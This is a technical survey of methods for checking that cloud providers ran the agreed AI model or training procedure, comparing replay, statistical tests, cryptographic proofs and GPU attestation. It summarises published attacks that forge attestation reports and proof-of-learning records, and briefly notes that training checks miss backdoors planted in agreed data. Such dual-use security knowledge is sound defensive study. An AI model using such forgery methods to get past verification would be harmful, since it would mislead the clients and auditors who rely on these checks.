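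These checks are exact except in attention, where GPU arithmetic isn't reproducible, so the client recomputes the result and accepts small differences. On two models with seven and eight billion weights, more than 99.8% of the values differed by at most one unit on the 8-bit scale for texts longer than 1,000 tokens. The largest differences were 8 and 9 units.

Attention also uses stored values from all earlier tokens, and a routine audit opens only a sample of them. The evidence about the rest is statistical, so the formula above applies. A deep audit opens everything the client requests, including these stored values.

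Recording the run slows generation by 12% to 14%, not counting the time to prepare the commitment, which LambdaClass measures separately. For Llama 70B, a routine audit of ten layers takes the client about 1.3 milliseconds per token, and a full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. If the client picked ten of the model's 80 layers at random, the sample would include a single faulty layer one time in eight. The full audit is quick enough that the client could often run it, but the provider has to keep its records until the audit period ends and send much more data.

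The Freivalds vectors are secret and reusable, so *CommitLLM* shares *Slalom*'s drawback that repeated checks can gradually leak the secret.

### IMMACULATE: sampling whole requests

A client can also sample requests instead of steps. *IMMACULATE* uses an auditor who sends questions like any other user. The provider returns each answer with a commitment to the scores it used to choose tokens. The auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving the commitment.

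The proof recomputes the answer with the committed full-precision model, using the provider's token choices so that the two runs cannot diverge. At each token, it measures how far the provider's probabilities are from the full-precision ones. If this distance exceeds a set limit at too many tokens in an answer, the auditor flags the request.

Auditing a single request often reveals little, especially if the provider only lowered the precision. The table gives the share of dishonestly handled requests that the audit flagged, across three sets of questions.

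| Advertised model | 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | Smaller model instead |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0–5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0–10.3% | not tested |

Repeated audits make up for these low rates. Suppose the provider lowers the precision of 10% of requests, and the auditor sends 3,000 requests a day and flags 1% of the affected ones. The auditor should then see three flags a day on average. *IMMACULATE* rejects the provider after four or more flags in one day, which would happen on at least 30% of days, so the provider would almost never go a month without being rejected.

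If the false-alarm rate per request is below 1 in 100,000, an honest provider has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being rejected on a given day. The experiments produced no false alarms, but their 1,500 questions were far too few to measure such a low rate directly. The 1 in 100,000 figure comes from a statistical model of rare events fitted to the honest runs.

If the provider lowered the precision of only 1% of requests, rather than the assumed 10%, the auditor would expect 0.3 flags a day and see four or more about once in ten years. The auditor could lower the limit to catch such a provider, but would then reject honest providers more often. The auditor also has to be indistinguishable from ordinary users, because a provider that recognised it could serve it the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one.

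Keeping the necessary records reduces throughput by at most 1%. Each audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, but the provider proves so few requests that the total time hardly changes. The paper describes its method as working without trusted hardware, but the prototype produces its evidence inside a protected area of an Intel processor. A cryptographic proof could replace this hardware, but the measured audit times would no longer apply.

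### A guarantee against other models only

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduce the overhead by accepting a weaker guarantee, which they call other-model soundness. The client should notice if the server ran a model that behaves substantially differently from the agreed one.

Ordinary soundness covers any wrong output, however the server produced it. A server could run the right model and alter one number, or start with a chosen answer and invent intermediate values to support it. Other-model soundness doesn't cover either case, because neither involves running another model. It also doesn't clearly cover a lightly quantized copy, whose behaviour may hardly differ from the original's.

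The check treats a network as neurons connected in layers. Each neuron's value should be

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where the aᵢ are the values of the neurons feeding into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights of those connections, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The server commits to all the values. The client picks one output neuron at random, asks for its value and its inputs, and checks the equation. It then picks one of those input neurons at random, checks that one in the same way, and continues until it reaches the prompt.

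Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking isolated neurons. This worked badly because inconsistencies tended to appear only in late layers, so a random neuron in an early layer usually passed. A path always crosses the late layers and ends at the input, which the client knows.

Anchuri and colleagues start from an observation in neural network research that if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their internal values must differ in at least one layer. A few random checks might still miss the difference, since it could be confined to a few neurons. They therefore state, as an explicit condition on the models, that such checks will find it, and they test this condition experimentally. In their experiments with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and Llama-2-7B, the check always distinguished models with very different behaviour.

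They also tried to forge records for wrong answers by gradient descent, by working backwards from the answer, and by swapping output scores. The check caught every attempt. This is evidence that the check may catch more than it guarantees, but only for the kinds of forgery they tried. A path visits one neuron per layer, so it will usually miss an isolated wrong value in a wide layer.

In return, the server can prepare its evidence in milliseconds instead of minutes. The opened values reveal information about the model, so this version doesn't suit a provider that wants to keep its weights secret. Anchuri and colleagues recommend it mainly for settings where clients ask many questions or where a provider faces a penalty when caught.

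### Replaying answers with the weights

A verifier who holds the weights can check some of the provider's answers by running them through the model again, without asking for a proof. Checking an answer is faster than generating it. The provider must generate tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it, but the verifier already has the whole text and can process all positions in parallel. It is still difficult to tell dishonest results from ordinary rounding differences.

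*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) compares the model's internal values. The provider packs the largest values from the final layer into a short fingerprint, and the verifier recomputes them and allows for small differences. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while storing all the final-layer values for Llama 3.1-8B would take 262 kilobytes. In experiments on several kinds of GPU, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and never rejected an honest run.

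A matching fingerprint is evidence that the agreed model processed the text, but the text could have come from elsewhere. *DiFR* (2025) addresses this by also checking how the provider chose each token. Language models normally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two honest runs can give different texts. *DiFR* has the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, which makes the choice predictable.

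Suppose the model gives two tokens, A and B, scores of 2.0 and 1.5. One standard sampling method adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the largest total. If the seed gives 0.3 for A and 1.1 for B, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the provider should return B. A rounding error of 0.01 wouldn't change that choice. If the provider returns A, the verifier sees a gap of 0.3, which is too large to plausibly come from rounding.

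This method uses the returned tokens as evidence, so the provider doesn't have to send anything else. Another version of *DiFR* compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. Both versions detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, according to Song's summary. At that level, a randomly chosen quantized sample would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time. *DiFR* also detected sampling errors and simulated bugs.

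Even with an AUC of 0.999, a verifier could have a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. If it replayed 10,000 honest answers a day, it would accuse an honest provider ten times a day. The evidence for TOPLOC and *DiFR* is mainly experimental, so it covers the deviations that their developers tested. It may not apply to a provider that designs its deviation to stay within the verifier's tolerance.

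Bit-exact replay removes the tolerance. If the provider and verifier perform every operation with the same rounding in the same order, honest results are identical and any difference is an error. Existing systems often don't achieve this, even when they appear deterministic. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that when inference with a fixed integer model was repeated on one GPU, 4 of 20 repetitions gave different tokens, and attributes this to the order of floating-point operations on the chip. Software that fixes the order can be slow. Song cites an overhead of 58% to 98% on a single GPU for Verde, a system with reproducible 32-bit operations. *Maverick*'s client already replays its part of the work bit for bit.

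Even a perfect replay can detect false answers only among those the verifier selects. If the verifier replays a random 1% of answers, a provider that falsifies 500 answers escapes detection with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, while one that falsifies a single answer escapes detection 99% of the time.

Replay also requires information that most customers don't have. The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt (including any instructions the provider added), and any hidden reasoning. A commercial provider with a secret model usually won't give its customers any of these. An independent auditor could hold them under a confidentiality agreement, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

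### Tests that use only the returned text

A customer without the weights or the provider's cooperation can still compare the provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected many answers to the same prompts from each source and tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Of 31 commercial endpoints offering Llama models, 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by Meta's released weights.

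That result shows that differences were common in 2024, but it doesn't give a current rate of substitution or show that 11 providers were dishonest. Quantization, a software bug or an unannounced edit to the prompt can all change the distribution, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes.

The test also becomes much weaker when the provider uses another model for only some answers. If it sends a fifth of its requests to another model, the distribution of answers shifts a fifth as much as it would if every request went there. The number of answers needed to detect a shift is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the shift's size, so the customer needs about 25 times as many. *IMMACULATE* needs only about five times as many audits, because it checks each request separately.

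Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that statistical tests on text need many queries and fail to detect subtle substitutions. Song cites their work as showing that model equality testing fails when the provider substitutes 20% of answers or fewer. Some providers return probabilities with each token, which give tests more information to use, but Cai, Shi and colleagues found that these tests also fail because of ordinary variation in production systems. They recommend trusted hardware instead.

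Text-only tests are still useful for customers who have no other evidence. They require only ordinary access to the service, and a large, persistent difference is a good reason to ask the provider for an explanation or an audit. But a passed test gives little assurance about any particular answer, because the test measures average behaviour.

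## Checking outsourced training

A client that outsources training gets back a file of weights and has nothing to compare it with unless somebody repeats the run. Under Peng and colleagues' definition, a training check should show that these weights result from running the declared procedure on the committed data. In most practical checks, the provider commits to a record of the run and somebody else repeats part of the training. The main difficulty is getting an honest repetition to match the original.

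### Why training is harder to check than one answer

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as long-running, stateful and often randomized, and each of these properties makes it harder to check.

To repeat step 5,000 of a training run, an auditor needs the state of the run after step 4,999. In *ReplayAudit*, an auditing system for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list what that state must contain besides the weights: the running averages that the optimizer keeps for every weight, the state of the random-number generator, and the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and in the data. For a model with eight billion weights in 32-bit format and the common Adam optimizer, one such state takes about 96 gigabytes. Saving it after each of 10,000 steps would take nearly a petabyte.

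Errors are also hard to find because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Suppose the provider skips the update at step 100 but computes every other step correctly. All the later weights are wrong, but an auditor who checks single steps will find the fault only by checking step 100.

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. If the provider can choose these numbers freely, many different results are legitimate. The client therefore has to fix the random seeds and the order of the data before the run starts.

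Even then, two honest providers with different chips will round differently, and the differences carry over from each training step to the next. If every step enlarged a difference by 1%, it would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. A tolerance wide enough to accept the final weights of both honest runs could therefore also allow a lot of tampering.

The client also cannot judge the result by testing the finished model. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered steps of a 10,000-step run, 100 for each of ten images, to make an image-recognition network give chosen wrong answers on those images. They succeeded on all ten, while accuracy on the ordinary test fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

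### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the trainer keep a record of the training run as evidence that it did the work. The record was meant to help settle disputes over who owns a model and to check workers who train parts of a model for somebody else.

The record contains the initial weights, the weights at regular intervals and the list of examples in each batch. To check it, a verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training steps up to the next saved set and measures the distance between its weights and the saved ones. The verifier accepts the interval if the distance is below a threshold that allows for rounding. To save work, it can check only some intervals, giving priority to those with the largest weight changes.

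Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record takes at least as much computation as training the model, but their argument doesn't cover every record that the verifier would accept. They analysed a cheater who has the final weights and tries to run gradient descent backwards from them, which takes at least as much work as running it forwards. They also tested some other strategies, but a cheater doesn't have to use any of these methods.

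Researchers later found false records that passed the check and took less work to produce than training. The first attacks were hard to reproduce or worked only against weakened versions of the check. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), co-written by Jia and several others from the original team, then presented attacks that worked across different settings of the check. It concludes that a provably robust version requires a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. Proof-of-learning is therefore useful mainly as the starting point for later checks, which fix more of the run in advance or compare the results more strictly.

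### Verde: finding the first disagreement

If two providers run the same training job and return different weights, at least one is wrong. A client with little computing power can tell which by finding the first point where their computations differ, much as TAO does for disputes about inference. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this approach, called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to neural networks.

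Take a run of 8,000 steps with two providers. The referee can be the client itself.

1. Both providers receive the same starting weights, data and settings. After training, each sends a hash of its final state. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each provider sends hashes of 20 evenly spaced states, one every 400 steps. Suppose the hashes agree at step 5,200 and differ at step 5,600.
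3. Both providers rerun those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. The hashes agree at step 5,220 and differ at 5,240. They rerun these 20 steps as well, now with a hash for each one, which shows that step 5,237 is the first on which they disagree.
4. Both providers list the operations in step 5,237, such as matrix products, gradient computations and weight updates. For each operation they send a hash that covers its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation for which the hashes differ.
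5. The referee asks both providers for the details of that operation and decides who is wrong.

The last step depends on what the providers disagree about. If they name different operations, the referee looks at the model's description. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to an earlier state or operation that both accept. The referee has to compute something only if they agree on the operation and its inputs but not on its output. In that case, it gets the inputs from the providers and recomputes that one operation. The largest operations can be split further, into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

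A provider can't later change its list of operations, because the hash it sent for step 5,237 commits it to that list. In this example, each provider reruns 420 steps, about 5% of the run. With 100 saved states instead of 20, it would rerun about 1%, but the saved 32-bit weights of an eight-billion-weight model would take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

If at least one provider is honest, the referee always accepts its result, however many others are dishonest. One honest party achieves much more here than in the two-server pairing scheme, because every provider does the whole job.

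The guarantee disappears if no provider is honest. If all of them return the same wrong weights, there is no dispute and the client accepts. If they return different wrong weights, the referee eliminates all but one set and accepts that one. Arun and colleagues therefore warn against choosing providers that might collude or that rent from the same data centre.

### Making honest runs agree

Verde also needs honest providers to get identical results down to the last bit. Otherwise a rounding difference would put two honest providers in dispute, and the referee would blame one of them.

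Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of additions on every chip. The GPU can still compute different entries of a matrix product at the same time, but it must add the terms within each entry in a set order, which leaves some of its parallel circuits idle. The table gives the extra running time compared with PyTorch using Nvidia's routines.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
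|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

With two providers, training the one-billion-weight model on A100s takes about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run, and fine-tuning the larger model takes about 4.5 times. These figures understate the overhead compared with typical training, because the ordinary runs also used 32-bit numbers and most training now uses faster 16-bit formats. RepOps, as published, doesn't support 16-bit formats or runs spread over several GPUs, both of which large training runs need.

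In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh took another approach in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The provider computes each operation with extra digits and then rounds the result. Suppose the final format has three digits and two chips get 15.3412 and 15.3414. Both round to 15.3, so the difference disappears. But if they get 15.3499 and 15.3501, one rounds to 15.3 and the other to 15.4. The provider therefore records which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

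According to Arun and colleagues, training GPT-2 with this method takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, a smaller slowdown than RepOps causes. However, the record for the GPT-2 version with 1.5 billion weights grows by 18 megabytes per training step, or 18 terabytes over a million steps. The method also assumes that the differences between chips always stay within the extra digits, which is not guaranteed.

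*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor reproduce the rounding of Nvidia's matrix circuits on an ordinary processor, without any change to the provider's computation. To work out exactly how the circuits round, the researchers fed them small matrices whose results depend on one detail at a time, such as the order of additions, the number of digits kept or the treatment of leftover digits. They found that Ampere chips add sixteen products in two groups of eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit during the sum. Both generations cut off the remaining digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

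The imitation matched the real chips bit for bit in all 100,000 random tests with 16 × 16 matrices. It covers three generations of Nvidia chips and 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The auditor has to know which GPU the provider used. The method is slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple processor to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. By operation count, one training step on 2,048 tokens takes the equivalent of about 700 such multiplications in the linear layers of an eight-billion-weight model, so replaying the step would take around ten hours. An auditor could use the method to check a few disputed multiplications but not a long stretch of training.

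Badash and colleagues have not yet built their imitation into a complete model. Attention and other higher-level operations need similar work, because a bit-exact matrix product helps little if the surrounding operations round differently.

### OVIG: replaying with a tolerance

A client can avoid the need for exact agreement by accepting small differences, as proof-of-learning did. Su and colleagues designed *OVIG* to do this more safely for fine-tuning. Before training, the client publishes the starting model, the data, the settings, the random seeds and the limits for the later comparison. The procedure then continues as follows:

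1. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps.
2. It commits to the final model and to the whole sequence of saved states. The first state must match the agreed starting model and the last must match the returned one.
3. Only then does a public random number, which the provider could not have predicted, select the intervals for the audit.
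4. For each selected interval, every member of a committee loads the saved state at the start and repeats the training steps up to the end.
5. Each member compares its result with the provider's saved state and votes. A majority decides.

The end of one interval is also the start of the next, so the provider cannot hide a jump between them.

In the last step, the committee member compares gradients instead of weights. It computes one gradient at its own final weights and another at the provider's, using the same batch of data. According to Su and colleagues, the optimizer often scales or clips changes before they reach the weights, which can make tampering harder to detect there. They also set limits for many percentiles of the differences between the gradients, because a single overall distance can miss a large change in a few entries. As in TAO, the limits are three times the values measured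 in honest runs on different GPUs.

*OVIG* caught every provider shortcut it tested: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with fewer bits than agreed and altering the input data. For each model and interval length, Su and colleagues tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals, and the check rejected all 200 and none of the honest ones. The differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the allowed limits.

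A harder test used an adversary who knows the limits and makes the largest change that stays within them. The adversary tried to change the model's answer on 100 examples where its top two choices were nearly tied, so a small change should have been enough. Without a check, the adversary succeeded in 86% of cases on Qwen3-4B and in every case on two other models. It never succeeded within *OVIG*'s limits. Su and colleagues then replaced those limits with a limit on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning. The table gives the adversary's success rate.

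| Model | 1 step per interval | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With *OVIG*'s limits, the rate stayed at 0% for every model and interval length. This is good evidence that its comparison is much stricter, but each attack lasted only 100 steps, so the test does not show how much small permitted changes could add up over a long run.

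False alarms were rare in most settings. Using limits from the first 100 steps and no safety factor, the check rejected at most 0.433% of the 3,000 honest steps that followed. With the safety factor, it never rejected an honest run on one GPU when using limits from another. The highest rate was 1.1% of honest intervals, when the limits came from a different data set. Even that rate is high, because the provider loses its payment if a single interval is rejected. If rejections were independent, an audit of 25 intervals would reject about 24% of honest runs.

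All these detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee replays. In the recommended setting for a million-step run, it replays 25 of 500 intervals, which adds 14.3% to the computation. A provider that tampers with a single interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection, by the sampling formula. *OVIG* therefore makes the provider pay a deposit, about $493 in this example, which it can lose if the committee rejects its work. A client can set the deposit by estimating how much a provider would save by skipping work, but it is much harder to estimate what a hidden change to the model would be worth to an attacker.

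*ReplayAudit* tries to improve on purely random sampling, which requires an auditor to check 180 steps out of 200 for a 90% chance of selecting a single altered one. Xia and colleagues sample more heavily from steps where the provider's own log shows an unusual loss or weight change. The provider has to commit to the log before the draw, and the auditor replays each selected step to determine whether it was correct.

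This helped detect altered learning rates but not skipped updates. The group of unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In two tests with altered learning rates, using the log reduced the audit time needed for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step by 49% and 67%. In a test with skipped updates, it increased that time by 38%. An auditor who doesn't know how the provider might cheat can't tell in advance whether the log will shorten or lengthen the audit. A dishonest provider can also write a smooth-looking log.

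### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof lets others check the training without repeating its steps, and it can keep the weights and data secret. It must cover the forward pass, as a proof of inference does, and also the backward pass and the weight update. In 2024 a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network.

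Training proofs for language models so far cover only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices and trains only the thin ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers. The provider still has to prove the forward and backward passes through the whole model, but it has to make new commitments to only a few weights after each step.

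*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step used one training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove on an A100 GPU. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang) measured the same system, now called VeriLoRA, with texts of different lengths.

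| Model | Tokens | Proving one step | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 64 | 38 s | 11.6 s |
| 7 billion weights | 2,048 | 253 s | 39.7 s |
| 13 billion weights | 64 | 44.7 s | 12.8 s |
| 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 327 s | 46.9 s |

The largest model for which these works report a proof of a training step has 13 billion weights. At 327 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost four days on one GPU.

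Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Their detailed measurements for the smaller model give 5,000 to 11,100 times, but the higher figure implies that an ordinary step on 2,048 tokens takes 23 milliseconds. The arithmetic alone would take about 0.2 seconds at the A100's peak speed, so the thousandfold estimate is more believable. Even so, checking the proof takes far longer than running the step on the same GPU. A client that has such a GPU and is allowed to see the data and weights would do better to replay the step.

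*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a different system that produces one small proof for a whole run. It reports faster times than *zkLoRA*, at 16.8 seconds per step for a LoRA of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, both with 2,048 tokens. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. Xia and colleagues note that the paper doesn't give the size of the model, so the two systems' speeds are hard to compare.

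These proofs share two limits with proofs of inference. They cover a version of the computation that uses rounded integers. Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether training stays accurate with such number formats. The commitments in *zkLoRA* also rely on an elliptic curve, so the doubts raised about such curves in December 2026 apply to them too.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer proves how well the finished model scores on texts chosen by the auditor, instead of proving the training steps. The trainer must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, which prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to the test. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights, it was 131 seconds, the sum of separate measurements of the main operations. But the proof concerns only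 the model's score, so it would be just as valid for a model that the trainer had copied from somebody else or trained on other data.

### Correct steps, agreed data and hidden behaviour

A check on training can support three claims: that the provider carried out the agreed steps, that it used the agreed data, and that the resulting model has no hidden behaviour. Verde, *OVIG* and *zkLoRA* address the first claim, either for every step or for a sample of steps.

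The second claim needs a commitment to the data before training starts. Without one, a consistent record may not establish which examples the provider used. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains the problem for proof-of-learning. If two records with different examples lead to the same final model and both pass, the records contradict each other about whether the model was trained on the examples that appear in only one of them. A client that supplies the data itself can prevent this by publishing the commitment and the order of the batches, as *OVIG* requires. The *ReplayAudit* prototype checks the hash and position of each batch, but has no proof that the batch belongs to the agreed data set.

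A commitment fixes the data but doesn't guarantee their quality. If the agreed data contain deliberately planted harmful examples, an honest provider will train on them correctly and pass every check. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from what *ReplayAudit* is meant to catch. The same applies to a starting model that already contains a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

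Checking the training steps can therefore rule out hidden behaviour that the provider adds by departing from the procedure, but not behaviour that the procedure itself produces. To look for that, a client has to examine the data and the finished model. The scores in *zkLLMPoT* can help, because the auditor may choose texts that test whether the model refuses harmful requests. But the scores cover only the texts the auditor chose, so they would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

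## What must still be assumed about the provider

Most of the checks described so far require the provider to supply something, such as a record of the run or a proof. A developer who can't get that can rely on a contract, rent hardware that signs a statement of what it is running, or give the same job to a second provider. Each option relies on an assumption about a company, a chip or a building instead of an error bound.

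### Contracts and reputation

A contract deters cheating if the provider expects to lose more from cheating than it gains. The penalty, which includes lost customers, must be larger when the client is less likely to notice and prove the cheating.

A client that sees only text may have very little chance of proving that the provider substituted another model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about as often as guessing. MMLU exam scores hardly helped either, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. If it doesn't disclose the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, it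 can blame a low score on that setting.

Even a clear difference may not prove a breach. Cai, Shi and colleagues ran two models locally, always choosing the most probable token, and compared the outputs with those of several commercial services on 100 questions. The outputs never matched exactly. A contract that only names a model therefore gives the client little to enforce. A more useful contract would also specify a hash of the weights, the number format, the sampling settings, the permitted differences and a right to audit.

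Concern for reputation best deters a provider that cheats to save money, because it has to cheat on many requests to save much, and each one adds to the risk of exposure. Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya relied on this when they accepted a 50% chance of detection. Reputation gives little protection against an intruder or a dishonest employee who alters one answer, since the penalty falls on the company instead of the attacker. It also doesn't prevent bugs like those that degraded Claude's answers in 2025.

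### How a chip vouches for its software

Secure hardware is meant to protect a computation from the operator of the machine. The enclave in *Slalom* was an early example. Cloud companies now offer confidential virtual machines, whole rented systems whose memory the processor encrypts so the operator can't read it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continued it in the newer Blackwell generation.

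The client learns what is running through attestation, in which the hardware signs a description of its own state. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for the H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware (the built-in control software) carries a valid signature. It then combines its secret with hashes of the firmware to derive a second key, which it will use to sign reports.
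3. A program in the confidential virtual machine, called the verifier, collects the GPU's certificates. It follows their signatures back to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of that certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
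5. The verifier downloads the correct values from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. If any differ, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.
6. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

The main processor signs a separate report on the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and a remote client needs both reports. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same steps for a single Blackwell GPU.

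Valid reports are evidence that genuine chips started with the expected software, but they contain no evidence about the answer. A GPU with a defect that silently corrupts results can still sign a valid report, and a buggy serving program has the same hash on every machine. To conclude that the agreed model ran, the client also needs measurements of the serving program and the weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues point out that this requires open-source software and some way to check the hashes of the weights.

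The client also has to trust the chip maker. According to its *Architecture Overview*, NVIDIA supplies the reference values and runs a service that compares them with the GPU's report. Clients can run the comparison themselves, but they still depend on NVIDIA's keys and reference values. Gu and colleagues note that much of the system is closed, which makes it hard for outsiders to inspect. They found that some control data travelled unencrypted between the processor and the GPU, which a hostile operator might be able to use to partly undermine the integrity of a run. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

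If a job needs several GPUs, the client must also trust the operator to configure the switches between them and route the data correctly. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines Blackwell B300 systems, in which switches connect up to eight GPUs. A client can verify that each GPU is in protected mode and that the links between them are working, but it cannot verify the program that configured the switches or the routing tables that determine where the data go.

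### What the protection costs

Secure hardware slows AI work far less than cryptographic proofs do. The table shows how much throughput fell when the protection was on.

| GPU | Workload | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama-3-8B, one request at a time | 15% | Cai, Shi and colleagues |
| H100 | Llama-3-8B, 64 requests at once | 3% | Cai, Shi and colleagues |
| B300 | Models that use all their weights for each token | 13–14% | Yin and Wang |
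| B300 | Models that use only some of their weights for each token | 25–28% | Yin and Wang |
| B200 | Inference, well configured | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Inference, standard software settings | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic itself. On the B300, large matrix products ran at 99.8% of their normal speed. The delay comes from encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each command sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In their test program, generating a token required 181 separate commands and took 2.4 times as long as without protection. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

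This explains why the figures vary so much. Software written for unprotected GPUs sends many small messages because they normally take almost no time. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed on one model by changing a single setting. Both teams work for companies in this field, Phala and Confidential.ai, and many of the B300 figures come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

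### When a valid signature is false

Several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 produced valid attestations for machines that should have failed the check. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on, which let them sign any report. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a report from another computer while their own workload ran unprotected.

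*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that after one brief visit to a server, an attacker can use software alone to make their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

Chip makers don't promise to prevent physical attacks like this one. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix for the attack from Chuang and colleagues, because SEV-SNP isn't designed to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position on its own products. This is a reasonable engineering limit, but it leaves a gap for developers who want protection from a cloud company, since the company owns the building and can open the servers.

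The assumption can also fail without physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious operator read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid reports.

A genuine attestation report may also come from a machine other than the one receiving the client's data. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the client's encrypted connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). None stopped an attacker from showing the client a legitimate server's report while diverting the client's data to a compromised machine.

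Some services now try to verify where the hardware is. Intel's and AMD's reports don't show the machine's location, so *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes matching them with a second signed report that shows the machine belongs to a known cloud company. This helps a client who distrusts a small firm that rents its servers from a large cloud, since the firm's staff can't touch those servers, but the client must still trust the large cloud, which signs the second report.

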